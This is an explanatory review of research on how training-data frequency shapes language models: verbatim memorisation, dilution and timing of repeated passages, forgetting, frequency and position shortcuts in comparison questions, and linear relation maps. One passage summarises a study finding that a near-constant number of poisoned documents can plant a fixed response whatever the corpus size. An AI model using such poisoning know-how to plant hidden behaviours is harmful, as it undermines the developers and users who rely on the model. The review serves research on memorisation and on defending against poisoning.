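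This only weakly supports the theory. If page views grow faster or more slowly than mentions in the training text, the exponent will be wrong. The method would also produce a cutoff for a model whose accuracy rose smoothly with popularity, so it can't show that real facts have a sharp threshold. Gu and colleagues used the trend across 30 models to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion weights, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

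## Repeated passages: does the count or the share matter?

Language models can store a text itself as well as the facts in it. Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to continue a specific passage from its training data word for word. It raises copyright and privacy problems, and it can inflate test scores if the corpus contains the test questions. Researchers can also use it to separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of their share of the training data, by inserting the same passage into corpora of different sizes.

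### Testing for memorisation

Researchers usually give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest exactly. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the opening and the continuation are each 50 tokens long in the common version. Many tests always take the most probable next token, so the model gets only one attempt. These tests miss passages that the model would produce if sampled repeatedly. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), a single attempt recovered 1.3% of passages from one Pythia model, while many random attempts recovered up to 9%. The undercount was worse for larger models and for text with more copies.

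The test can also count passages that the model never memorised. A capable model can finish a standard legal notice because it has processed thousands of similar ones. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) concluded that most continuations that pass the test are common text, and that the proportion of true memorisation generally falls as models grow. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, points out that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is also often the reconstruction of a template. The best safeguard is to compare the model with one that never trained on the passage.

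### Copies and duplicates

Early work showed that duplicates in training data make models memorise more text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text. Over 1% of the unprompted output of models trained on data with such duplicates was copied verbatim from that data. When the researchers removed duplicates and trained again, the models produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Removing only exact copies is not enough to prevent memorisation, however. *Merlin* (2026) cites an experiment in which near-duplicates contributed about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies.

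In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the opening. A tenfold increase in model size raised memorisation by about 19 percentage points, according to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023). The effect of size held up when Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other models, but the effect of copies was less consistent, which they attributed to peculiarities of the training sets.

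These results can't show whether the count or the share matters, because within one corpus, a passage with twice as many copies also makes up twice the share of the text. Count and share also rise together in some newer controlled experiments, such as *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which repeated book excerpts between 1 and 128 times alongside a fixed 100 billion tokens of web text.

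### The Hubble models

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, covering every combination of two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without a set of inserted texts. The inserted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and test questions.

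The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts with many copies were no simpler on average than the rest. They also deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

When passages had the same number of copies in both corpora, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test. A passage with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 weight updates in the smaller corpus and about once every 15,000 in the larger.

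Wei and colleagues conclude that how well a model memorises a text depends on the text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Their experiment clearly rules out the idea that only the count matters, but it is weaker evidence that only the share matters. If only the share mattered, five times as many copies would exactly offset a corpus five times larger. The experiment can't test this directly because the number of copies rises by a factor of four from one group of passages to the next, so no group in one corpus has quite the same share as a group in the other.

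Comparisons of finished models are consistent with dilution but provide little evidence for it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found the lowest memorisation rate in the first OLMo models, whose corpus was larger than Pythia's, but the model families also differ in how their developers trained them.

How many copies a model needs depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus had measurably lower loss after four copies, but it began to reproduce passages word for word only after 16. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model almost always supplied a missing detail when given the rest of the text, but did so much less often when given only the person's name.

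Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies. With many exposures, the larger of these models picked out a person's details from the name alone better than the model trained on exact copies, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results on varied wording. But models trained on paraphrased multiple-choice questions did no better than chance on the original questions.

### When the copies appear

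In six further runs, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. The count and the overall share were the same in every run, but memorisation depended heavily on when the copies came. The finished model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, and it memorised more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole of training. Checkpoints from the single-quarter runs help explain the difference, as memorisation of passages with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

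By contrast, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorisation in Pythia models happens early in training. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because that study followed sequences already known to be memorised and so provides little evidence about passages that a model learned early and then forgot.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found a different pattern in smaller models. Test questions had the largest effect when their copies were spread evenly through training, and the smallest when most copies came near the beginning. The copies were placed at random, so few questions can have had copies bunched as tightly as those in the last quarter of Hubble's training.

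The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may also matter. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) used eight copies of each sequence and changed only their position in training. Later copies had a stronger effect when the learning rate was constant. When it declined, however, the median memorisation score was 8.76 for early copies and 1.32 for late ones, presumably because the last updates were too small to teach the model much. Hubble's learning rate also declined, but never below a tenth of its peak, which may be why late copies still had a strong effect there.

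### Growing the model along with the corpus

Hubble's result seems to conflict with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that a near-constant number of unusual documents taught a fixed response to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, whatever the size of the corpus. One difference is that its main comparison gave larger models more text, about 20 tokens per weight, whereas Hubble changed the size of the corpus but not the size of the model.

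Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven benchmarks into web text and measured how much better a model did on those questions than on similar questions it had not been trained on. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the corpus held about 5 billion tokens. When the corpus held about 37 billion tokens, 12 copies had no measurable effect.

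They then increased the corpus with the model, keeping 20 tokens per weight. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Weights | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

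Between the smallest model and the largest, each question's share of the corpus fell about 13-fold, yet the gain from four copies grew from 6 points to 16. The gain from 144 copies shrank only because every model was already close to a perfect score on those questions. Bordt and colleagues see no clear trend overall. So the same experiments show strong dilution when only the corpus grows, but none for small numbers of copies when the model grows with it.

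Larger models make up for dilution partly because they learn more from each copy. On a fixed corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points for the model with 124 million weights and by 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion. Hubble shows the same effect at a larger scale. Wei and colleagues measured the chance that a random inserted passage has a lower loss than a random passage the model never processed, so a score of 0.5 means the test detects no memorisation. These are the results for passages from little-read books in the corpus of 500 billion tokens.

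| Copies | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model reached 0.73 with 16 copies, while the smaller one needed 64.

Larger models also seem to forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, trained them on four copies of each test question, and then continued with ordinary text. The copies raised the larger model's accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 25,000 more updates. The smaller model forgot faster, and when the researchers stretched its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio between the two models' sizes, the curves almost coincided.

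If memories generally last for an amount of text proportional to the model's size, then increasing the model and the corpus together would leave about the same fraction of them at the end of training. That would largely explain a near-constant count, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. Huang and colleagues found that larger models retained rare tasks better, which provides some indirect support because they varied the gap between a task's appearances without changing its overall frequency.

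Neither effect fully explains the result from Souly and colleagues. They also trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the documents were about as effective as before. The amount of text therefore varied fourfold with model size held fixed, nearly as much as the fivefold range in Hubble.

### How later training overwrites a passage

Bordt and colleagues tested whether forgetting depends only on how long training continues or also on what the model trains on next. They inserted test questions early in the training of their smallest model. After the model had trained on another 100 tokens of new text per weight, even questions with 144 copies had no remaining effect. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting before the effect was gone. A model therefore appears to need new text to forget a passage entirely.

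Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If the learning rate at update *i* is γ*ᵢ* and the decay setting is λ, the fraction of an early update that remains directly in the weights is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ*ₙ*λ)

where *n* is the number of later updates. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay setting of 0.1, each factor is 0.99998, and after 36,000 updates about 49% remains. Stronger weight decay made models forget faster, but they also forgot without any, and always faster than the formula implies.

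The formula also leaves much of Hubble's forgetting unexplained. With Hubble's settings, roughly half of an update from the end of the first quarter would remain in the final weights, yet the finished model had lost the passages. Most of the loss must therefore come from later updates interfering with earlier ones. Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a rough lower limit on forgetting and estimate that Llama 3 with 405 billion weights has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They warn that random strings and other unique information may behave differently from test questions.

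It is less clear whether the amount of later text or the number of updates matters. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained models to retrieve web pages, found that forgetting followed the learning rate summed over updates, even with batches up to four times larger. Gu and colleagues had found that batch size made little difference to whether a model learned biographies. Hubble used the same batch size for both corpora, so the amount of text and the number of updates grew together, and its results can't separate their effects.

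Overwriting affects fixed responses as well. Souly and colleagues found that further ordinary training weakened the response, though slowly.

### Passages and fixed responses

The remaining difference may lie in what the model has to learn. A book passage of 1,000 characters contains hundreds of bits of information, and each passage is different. A fixed response takes up little capacity, and every document that contains it reinforces the same text. It may also appear in a context so distinctive that ordinary text rarely trains the model to predict something else there. Such a response should be worth storing even when it is very rare, by the capacity argument that Gu and colleagues used to explain the critical share for biographies.

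This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a distinctive marker greatly reduced the harm from junk text, which suggests that an unusual context can protect what a model learns. In Hubble, a weaker test of whether related text matters, Wei and colleagues found little or no difference in how well models memorised popular and obscure books. They had expected models to memorise popular books better, since other documents are more likely to discuss them.

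A proper test would put long passages and short fixed responses into the same training runs, and vary the model and the corpus separately. Recent fine-tuning work suggests that it would also need to vary the kind of text added. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding ordinary examples to a fixed number of unusual ones sometimes strengthened the unusual ones' effect.

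## Choosing the larger country: how shortcuts based on frequency arise and fade

Frequency can affect how a model chooses between answers, as well as what it recalls or copies. When a question offers two familiar names, the model may simply pick the one that appears more often in its training data. Chan and colleagues studied this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and tracked how models' answers changed during pretraining.

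### Three ways to answer

Brazil covers about 8.5 million square kilometres and France about 552,000, but France appears about three times as often in the OLMo 2 corpus. When asked which country is larger, a model that compares the areas will answer Brazil, while one that picks the more frequent name will answer France. A model that goes by position, for example by always picking the first name in the question, will also answer France if France comes first, so Chan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders. With Brazil first, the model that goes by position switches to Brazil, but the one that goes by frequency still answers France.

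Frequency gives the wrong answer for this pair, but it works fairly well overall. Across all the countries, the logarithm of the number of mentions has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the area. If both logarithms followed a normal distribution, the chance that the more frequent of two countries is also the larger would be

1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π

or about 71%. The real distributions are not exactly normal, so this is a rough figure. Still, a model could do much better than a coin toss without having learned any geography.

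Chan and colleagues used nine such comparisons, covering countries, US states, universities, films and people. Examples include states' populations, films' box-office earnings and people's birth years. Each comparison comes in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller", which makes 18 variants.

### Finding out which strategy a model follows

At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two names, at the first token where the names differ. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a choice between two options:

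P(first name) = σ(*a* × log(count₁/count₂) + *b* × log(value₁/value₂) + *c*)

The counts are the mentions that the model had processed by that checkpoint. The researchers obtained them by adapting Batch Search. The values are the true figures for whatever the question asks about, such as area. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a probability. The constant *c* is the same for every pair, so it captures any general preference for the first or the second name.

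The researchers measured each feature's importance by removing it and fitting the formula again. If the formula predicts 90% of the model's choices with all three features but only 75% without frequency, frequency has an importance of 15 percentage points. The feature with the highest importance defines the dominant phase at that checkpoint. The researchers also tried many other features, including the countries' populations and economic output, but the three in the formula gave the best fit.

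Asking about each pair in both orders also directly checks the position score. After training on 84 billion tokens, the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights compared birth years with a position importance of 32.7 points. For 72.5% of the pairs, it chose whichever person came second, so swapping the names changed its answer.

The scores for frequency and value are harder to interpret because the two features are correlated. As *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) points out, the importance score from dropping a feature depends on how strongly that feature correlates with the others. Suppose a model always picks the larger country. Without area, the formula can still predict many of its choices from frequency, so area scores lower than it would if the two were unrelated. The score also doesn't show direction, since a model that avoided frequent names could give frequency as high a score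 as one that favoured them.

### Adding sentences that state the answer

For their controlled experiments, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights from scratch, with two passes over a mixture of about a billion tokens. They trained each model three times from different random starts. These small models never learned to compare areas from ordinary text alone, so the researchers replaced some of the text with task sentences, which use the test's wording to name two countries and state which is larger.

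| Task sentences' share of the text | Task tokens per pass | What followed the frequency phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Position, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | 1 million | A short position phase, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | Correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

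Training lasted 7,560 steps. The frequency phase was nearly identical in all four mixtures. It was strongest at step 200, but that was the first checkpoint the researchers saved, so it may have peaked earlier. It had faded by step 1,000.

Chan and colleagues conclude that correct comparison requires a critical density of task sentences, much like the critical share for biographies. But they tested only four shares, zero and three others, each ten times the last, so the results can't show how sharp the threshold is. The smallest nonzero share also leaves out most pairs of countries. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, a share of 0.01% provides about 5,000 sentences per pass, and there are more than 23,000 pairs.

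At a share of 1%, a model could memorise the answer for each pair. To test this, the researchers trained another model without task sentences for a random fifth of the pairs. Area became about as important for those pairs as for the rest, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. It may still not have learned any areas, because every country appeared in many other task sentences and a model could rank the countries from those comparisons alone. "Correct comparison" therefore means that the model's choices follow the true values, whether or not it retrieves two numbers and compares them.

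### Making every country about equally common

In a second set of experiments, the researchers kept task sentences at 0.1% and changed how often each country appeared. They made the distribution of country mentions either Zipfian or roughly uniform, separately for the ordinary text and the task sentences. The most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the least common when both distributions were Zipfian, and 11 times as often when both were roughly uniform.

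When the ordinary text was Zipfian, models went through a strong frequency phase whichever task sentences they received. When the ordinary text was uniform, the phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the task sentences were uniform too. In that condition, correct comparison also emerged earliest and had the highest importance score. The phases came in the same order when models compared countries' economic output. In an earlier version of the paper, Chan and colleagues used models with 124 million weights and reported that the frequency phase disappeared under a uniform distribution. In the newer version, they describe it as weakened.

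The result was different for birth years, where the frequency phase was strong when the task sentences were Zipfian and weaker when they were uniform. Chan and colleagues suggest that the task sentences had more influence for birth years because ordinary text mentions people much less often than countries.

Part of the effect on the frequency phase comes from the measurement itself. When nearly all countries have about 10,000 mentions, the ratio between two counts is usually close to 1, so it can't predict much, however the model chooses. Evening out the counts should also remove most of the overlap between frequency and area, which would raise area's importance score even if the model were no better at the task. The earlier start of correct comparison is harder to explain by measurement, so it is better evidence that uneven frequencies slow learning.

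The change in subject matter is also a problem, because some of the passages chosen to even out the counts may have taught the models more geography. The experiment with task sentences is cleaner, because it replaced at most 1% of the ordinary text. It is therefore strong evidence that more task sentences cause a small model to learn the comparison. The evidence that the Zipfian distribution causes the frequency phase is somewhat weaker.

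Learning the comparison did not remove the bias completely. Chan and colleagues grouped pairs by how much more often the correct country appeared than the wrong one. Early in training, accuracy was high only when the correct country was far more common. The accuracy gap between groups shrank as training went on, but even late on, the model was more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one.

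### The same phases in larger models

The OLMo 2 models were trained on ordinary text with no added task sentences. Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints of each of the four sizes. For each model, the table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about which country is larger.

| Weights | First checkpoint | Lowest checkpoint | End of the main training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 59.8 | 44.3 | 60.9 |
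| 7 billion | 65.1 | 45.9 | 64.7 |
| 13 billion | 66.7 | 53.4 | 74.4 |
| 32 billion | 56.4 | 54.3 | 84.5 |

All four models went through a brief frequency phase and then a position phase. The model with 32 billion weights began to compare areas correctly at about 400 billion tokens, and the one with 13 billion at about 1 trillion, but the two smaller models never did. Accuracy alone is a poor test here, because one of those two, with 7 billion weights, ended at 64.7% even though area had almost no importance for its choices.

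The shift to position can make a model worse at the task. The accuracy of the 13-billion-weight model fell from 68.2% to 53.7% between 17 billion and 26 billion tokens. A model that always picks the same position gets exactly half the questions right, because each pair appears in both orders. Neither this habit nor a preference for frequent names explains scores of 44% or 46%, so the two smaller models must at times have tended to choose the smaller country for some other reason.

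Chan and colleagues also tested the largest model on all 18 variants. At its first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was dominant in 15 of them, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that the early choices reflect frequency and not partial knowledge of the answers. This is reasonable if the model favoured frequent names whether asked for the larger or the smaller value, but the importance scores alone can't show that. Over training, the phases mostly came in the order frequency, position, value, although some tasks skipped one.

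Because the first public checkpoints come several billion tokens into training, the researchers also repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the model with 1 billion weights. Frequency dominated at every checkpoint from step 200 onward in seven of the nine comparisons. For the areas of US states, the importance of frequency fell from 21.3 points at step 200 to 8.3 at step 1,000. The exceptions were film earnings and state populations, where value dominated. Chan and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the model was still inaccurate on both at the end of training. Overlap between the features may also have contributed, since films that earn more are probably mentioned more.

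This part of the study is observational. Nobody trained a large OLMo model on text in which country names appear equally often, and Chan and colleagues say they can't establish the causal role of the data at that scale. The same phases appear in the same order in the small models, which makes a causal explanation more plausible.

### Why frequency comes first

The early preference for frequent names may have little to do with comparing countries. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the probabilities that models give to words with simple counts from their training data. The comparison covered more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with three architectures and between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Early in training, the probabilities most closely matched how common each word is overall.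 They then matched how often a word follows the one before it, and later how often it follows longer sequences.

A model at the first stage will tend to give "France" a higher probability than "Brazil" after almost any text, including a question about which country is smaller. On this account, the model hasn't yet learned to use the question, so it isn't using frequency as a way to answer it.

The position phase is harder to explain. Chan and colleagues propose that each strategy is more difficult to learn than the previous one but eventually lowers the loss more. Picking a name by its position doesn't help with the comparison, so any benefit must come from other text. Ordinary writing often repeats a name from a few words earlier, and a model that learns to copy recent names would predict such text better. Chan and colleagues mention such copying as a possible cause but leave it for future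 work.

### Models that can state the values

A model may choose the wrong country as the more populous even if it can give both populations correctly. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten finished models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights on ten kinds of comparison, including river lengths, building heights and country populations. They asked each model for the two numbers separately and also to choose between the two names. Ranking the names by the model's own numbers was consistently more accurate than asking the model to choose directly.

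The test probably overstates the models' knowledge slightly, because when a response contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the correct value. But the gap was substantial, and the models were instructed to answer briefly.

To separate the shortcuts, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced set of questions. In half of them the more popular name was correct, and in half it was wrong. They did the same for the order of the names, for how closely each name is associated with words such as "longest", and for whether the model's own numbers gave the right ranking. All 16 combinations appeared equally often. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

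risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. Order had the largest effect of the three shortcuts, with a ratio of almost 2 for one model with 1.7 billion weights. Popularity had a smaller effect, with ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, but it appeared at every model size. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that position replaces frequency as the main influence while some frequency bias remains.

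Popularity is usually a helpful cue. The more popular country was also the more populous one in 68% of pairs, close to the rough estimate of 71% for mentions and area. But the more popular element had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because the best-known elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, tend to have low atomic numbers.

Larger models were better at comparing, though not always because they had more accurate numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but often made choices that contradicted them. The models with 32 billion weights relied on their numbers more when the two values were far apart or the estimates were accurate, while the smallest models showed little sign of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that the smaller OLMo 2 models fail because they lack the capacity to learn the task, but given these results, the models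 may have stored many of the areas without learning to use them in a comparison.

Letting three Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, less than one might expect. In a sample of the reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models, and models prompted to think step by step, were less influenced by the order of options in multiple-choice tests.

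Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views rather than counts in training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked how closely the two agree, using 2,000 names and the 7.4 trillion tokens behind two OLMo 3 models. The average rank correlation was 0.76, but they had deliberately chosen very common and very rare names, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Among the common names alone, it was 0.41. Lehmann and colleagues tested mostly well-known names, so their risk ratios may understate or overstate the effect of frequency in the training data.

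Some newer models answer such questions much more consistently than others. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models which of two US cities has the larger population. A single ranking of the 50 cities was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while OLMo 3 7B's required a mixture of about five rankings. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, because a model that always chose the more frequently mentioned city would also be consistent.

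## Facts such as "France, capital, Paris" as linear maps inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers, but researchers can also directly examine a step in how models produce them. To answer that the capital of France is Paris, a model has to turn the vector for "France" into one from which it predicts "Paris". For some relations, a single linear map approximates this step for nearly every subject, so the map that takes France to Paris also takes Japan to Tokyo. Merullo and colleagues found that these maps work best for relations whose terms often appear together in the pretraining corpus.

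### One map for a whole relation

A fact of this kind has a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an object (Paris). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models get from the subject to the object. They took the vector for the subject's last token at a layer partway through the model, *s*, and the vector at the end of the last layer, from which the model predicts the next token. Everything the model computes between the two is a function, *F*. It runs through many layers and could be very complicated, but for some relations it is close to

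*F*(*s*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*

*W* is a matrix, a table of numbers that stretches and rotates a vector, and *b* is a vector added to the result. Both are the same for every subject of the relation. Hernandez and colleagues call such a map a linear relational embedding.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the map for capitals turned (*x*, *y*) into (2*x* + 1, *x* + *y*). If France were at (1, 3) and Japan at (2, 0), the map would take them to (3, 4) and (5, 2). If the model then predicted "Paris" from (3, 4) and "Tokyo" from (5, 2), the same map would give both capitals. Linear maps are among the simplest structures that representations can have; others include circles and curves.

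In GPT-J, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so *W* has nearly 17 million. With that many adjustable numbers, a matrix could be fitted to give the right answer for a handful of countries, but its success on those countries would not be evidence about how the model works. Hernandez and colleagues therefore derived *W* from the model's own computation, rather than fitting it to a list of correct answers, and tested it on other subjects.

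The method resembles drawing a tangent to a curve. At *s* = 3, the curve *s*² has a slope of 6, and its tangent is 6*s* − 9. At *s* = 3.1 the tangent gives 9.6, very close to the true value of 9.61, but at *s* = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. For a language model, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each number in the output changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues calculated the Jacobian *Jᵢ* for each of eight example subjects *sᵢ*, then took

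*W* = average of *Jᵢ*
*b* = average of *F*(*sᵢ*) − *Jᵢsᵢ*

For each example, the prompt listed the other seven with their answers, so that the model would give the intended kind of answer. The resulting slopes were too shallow, so the researchers multiplied *W* by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J). An average of eight linear approximations can only work for new subjects if the model's computation is nearly linear across the whole range of subjects, which the method doesn't guarantee.

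### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues judge a map by two scores. One is faithfulness, the proportion of new subjects for which the map's top prediction matches the model's, whether or not the model is right. For almost half of their 47 relations, faithfulness in GPT-J was above 60%. Simpler alternatives did worse, including adding a constant vector to *s* and fitting a linear regression to the same number of examples.

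A map could match the model's answers without describing how the model produces them, so the second score, causality, comes from editing the model's vectors. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and gives "guitar" for Cat Stevens. If *o* and *o*′ are the output vectors for the two musicians, the map can be run backwards to find the change in the subject vector that should turn one answer into the other:

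Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

The researchers add Δ*s* to the vector for Miles Davis and let the model continue. They compute Δ*s* with an approximate inverse of *W* that uses only its strongest directions, because the weak ones would swamp the edit with noise. The edit succeeds if it changes the answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", and causality is the proportion of edits that succeed. The term refers to the effect of the subject vector on the answer, so a high score is not evidence that anything in the training data caused the map to form.

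Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because faithfulness can be misleading early in training. A barely trained model often outputs the same token for every subject, so a linear map that always outputs that token would have perfect faithfulness.

### How often the two terms appear together

Merullo and colleagues took 25 factual relations from the same dataset, such as companies and their headquarters, and dropped one from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". They fitted a linear map for each relation in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training. They also tested the fully trained GPT-J, using document counts from the Pile.

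Causality correlated most strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82), and less strongly with the subject's count alone (0.66) or the object's count alone (0.59). Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in models' answers to trivia questions.

Merullo and colleagues treat a map with causality above 0.9 as nearly perfect. Relations consistently had nearly perfect maps once their average co-occurrence exceeded about 1,000 in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo model. Some relations below these thresholds also had good maps. The threshold did not seem to depend on the stage of training, since relations that were common enough already had good maps at the earliest checkpoints.

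If that is right, the number of co-occurrences matters more than their share of the text for this kind of structure. A relation that reaches 1,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens is about 50 times as common in the text as one that needs 2 trillion tokens to get there. Gu and colleagues' results on invented biographies suggest the opposite, because a low share could prevent learning even after thousands of exposures. But they tested exact recall of arbitrary details, and a map can be good even if the model hasn't learned every fact in the relation well.

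A newer study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link with co-occurrence across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness correlated more strongly with the object's count (rank correlation 0.57) than with co-occurrence (0.46) or the subject's count (0.14). The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer study used faithfulness instead of causality, a somewhat different list of relations and counts over whole documents.

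Some of their data suggest that frequency matters within a single relation. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model named both cities correctly. The map for capitals gave the right city for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. It gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. The sample is small, but differences between relations can't explain the result, because the comparison uses only one.

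### Doubts about the threshold

Those differences are a serious problem for the main result. Hernandez and colleagues found that the relations with the poorest maps mostly have people or companies as answers, and suggested that a model can't encode so many possible answers linearly at a single layer. Many of these relations, such as people and their mothers, are probably also rare in text. Frequency would then correlate with the quality of the maps even if the actual cause were the number of possible answers.

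The faithfulness of the maps may also depend on how strongly the subject alone predicts the answer. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and used Jacobians from that prompt to estimate which words the subject's vector makes more likely. They then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked among those words. Although this ranking used no information about the relation, its correlation with the maps' faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 across the seven models they tested.

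On this account, the map for fathers is poor because few people are known for who their father is. This explanation is compatible with an effect of frequency, since a subject and an answer that often appear together probably become closely associated in the model. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's first token is, but they report no control for how often the subject and answer appear together, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

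A map may also not be specific to one relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the others. Many maps worked for several relations because they extracted a broad property, such as the country associated with a capital city or a dish. Rohweder and colleagues combined *b* from the map for capitals with *Ws* from the map for largest cities, and the hybrid named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original map. Apparently, *b* mostly selects the relation, while *Ws* carries what the model has stored about the country. If so, any text about France might help form the map for capitals, even if it never mentions Paris.

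The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they are hard to apply to individual facts. If one pair appears together 9,100 times and nine others 100 times each, the average is 1,000, but nine of the ten pairs are far below it. The cutoff of 0.9 is also a choice. Like Gu and colleagues' popularity cutoff, it would produce a threshold even if the maps improved smoothly.

Three models are also too few to show how the threshold depends on size, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. The two OLMo models differ in size but share a corpus, while GPT-J has a different corpus and design. The eight checkpoints add less evidence than they seem to, because the same relations are tested at each one, and any other difference between capitals and constellations is present every time. A direct test would remove enough co-occurrences to bring a relation below the supposed threshold, keep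 other text about the same subjects, and retrain the model.

### Recall without a good map

A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without having a good linear map for it. In the fully trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, causality and accuracy were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. But for the relation between stars and their constellations, accuracy was 84% with five solved examples in the prompt, while causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the corpus.

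The star names may help explain this exception. Many are catalogue designations such as "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations could work out the constellation without having stored anything about the star. The names also cause problems for the maps. For this star, Rohweder and colleagues found that the words most strongly associated with the subject's vector included "machining" and "manufacturing", presumably because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

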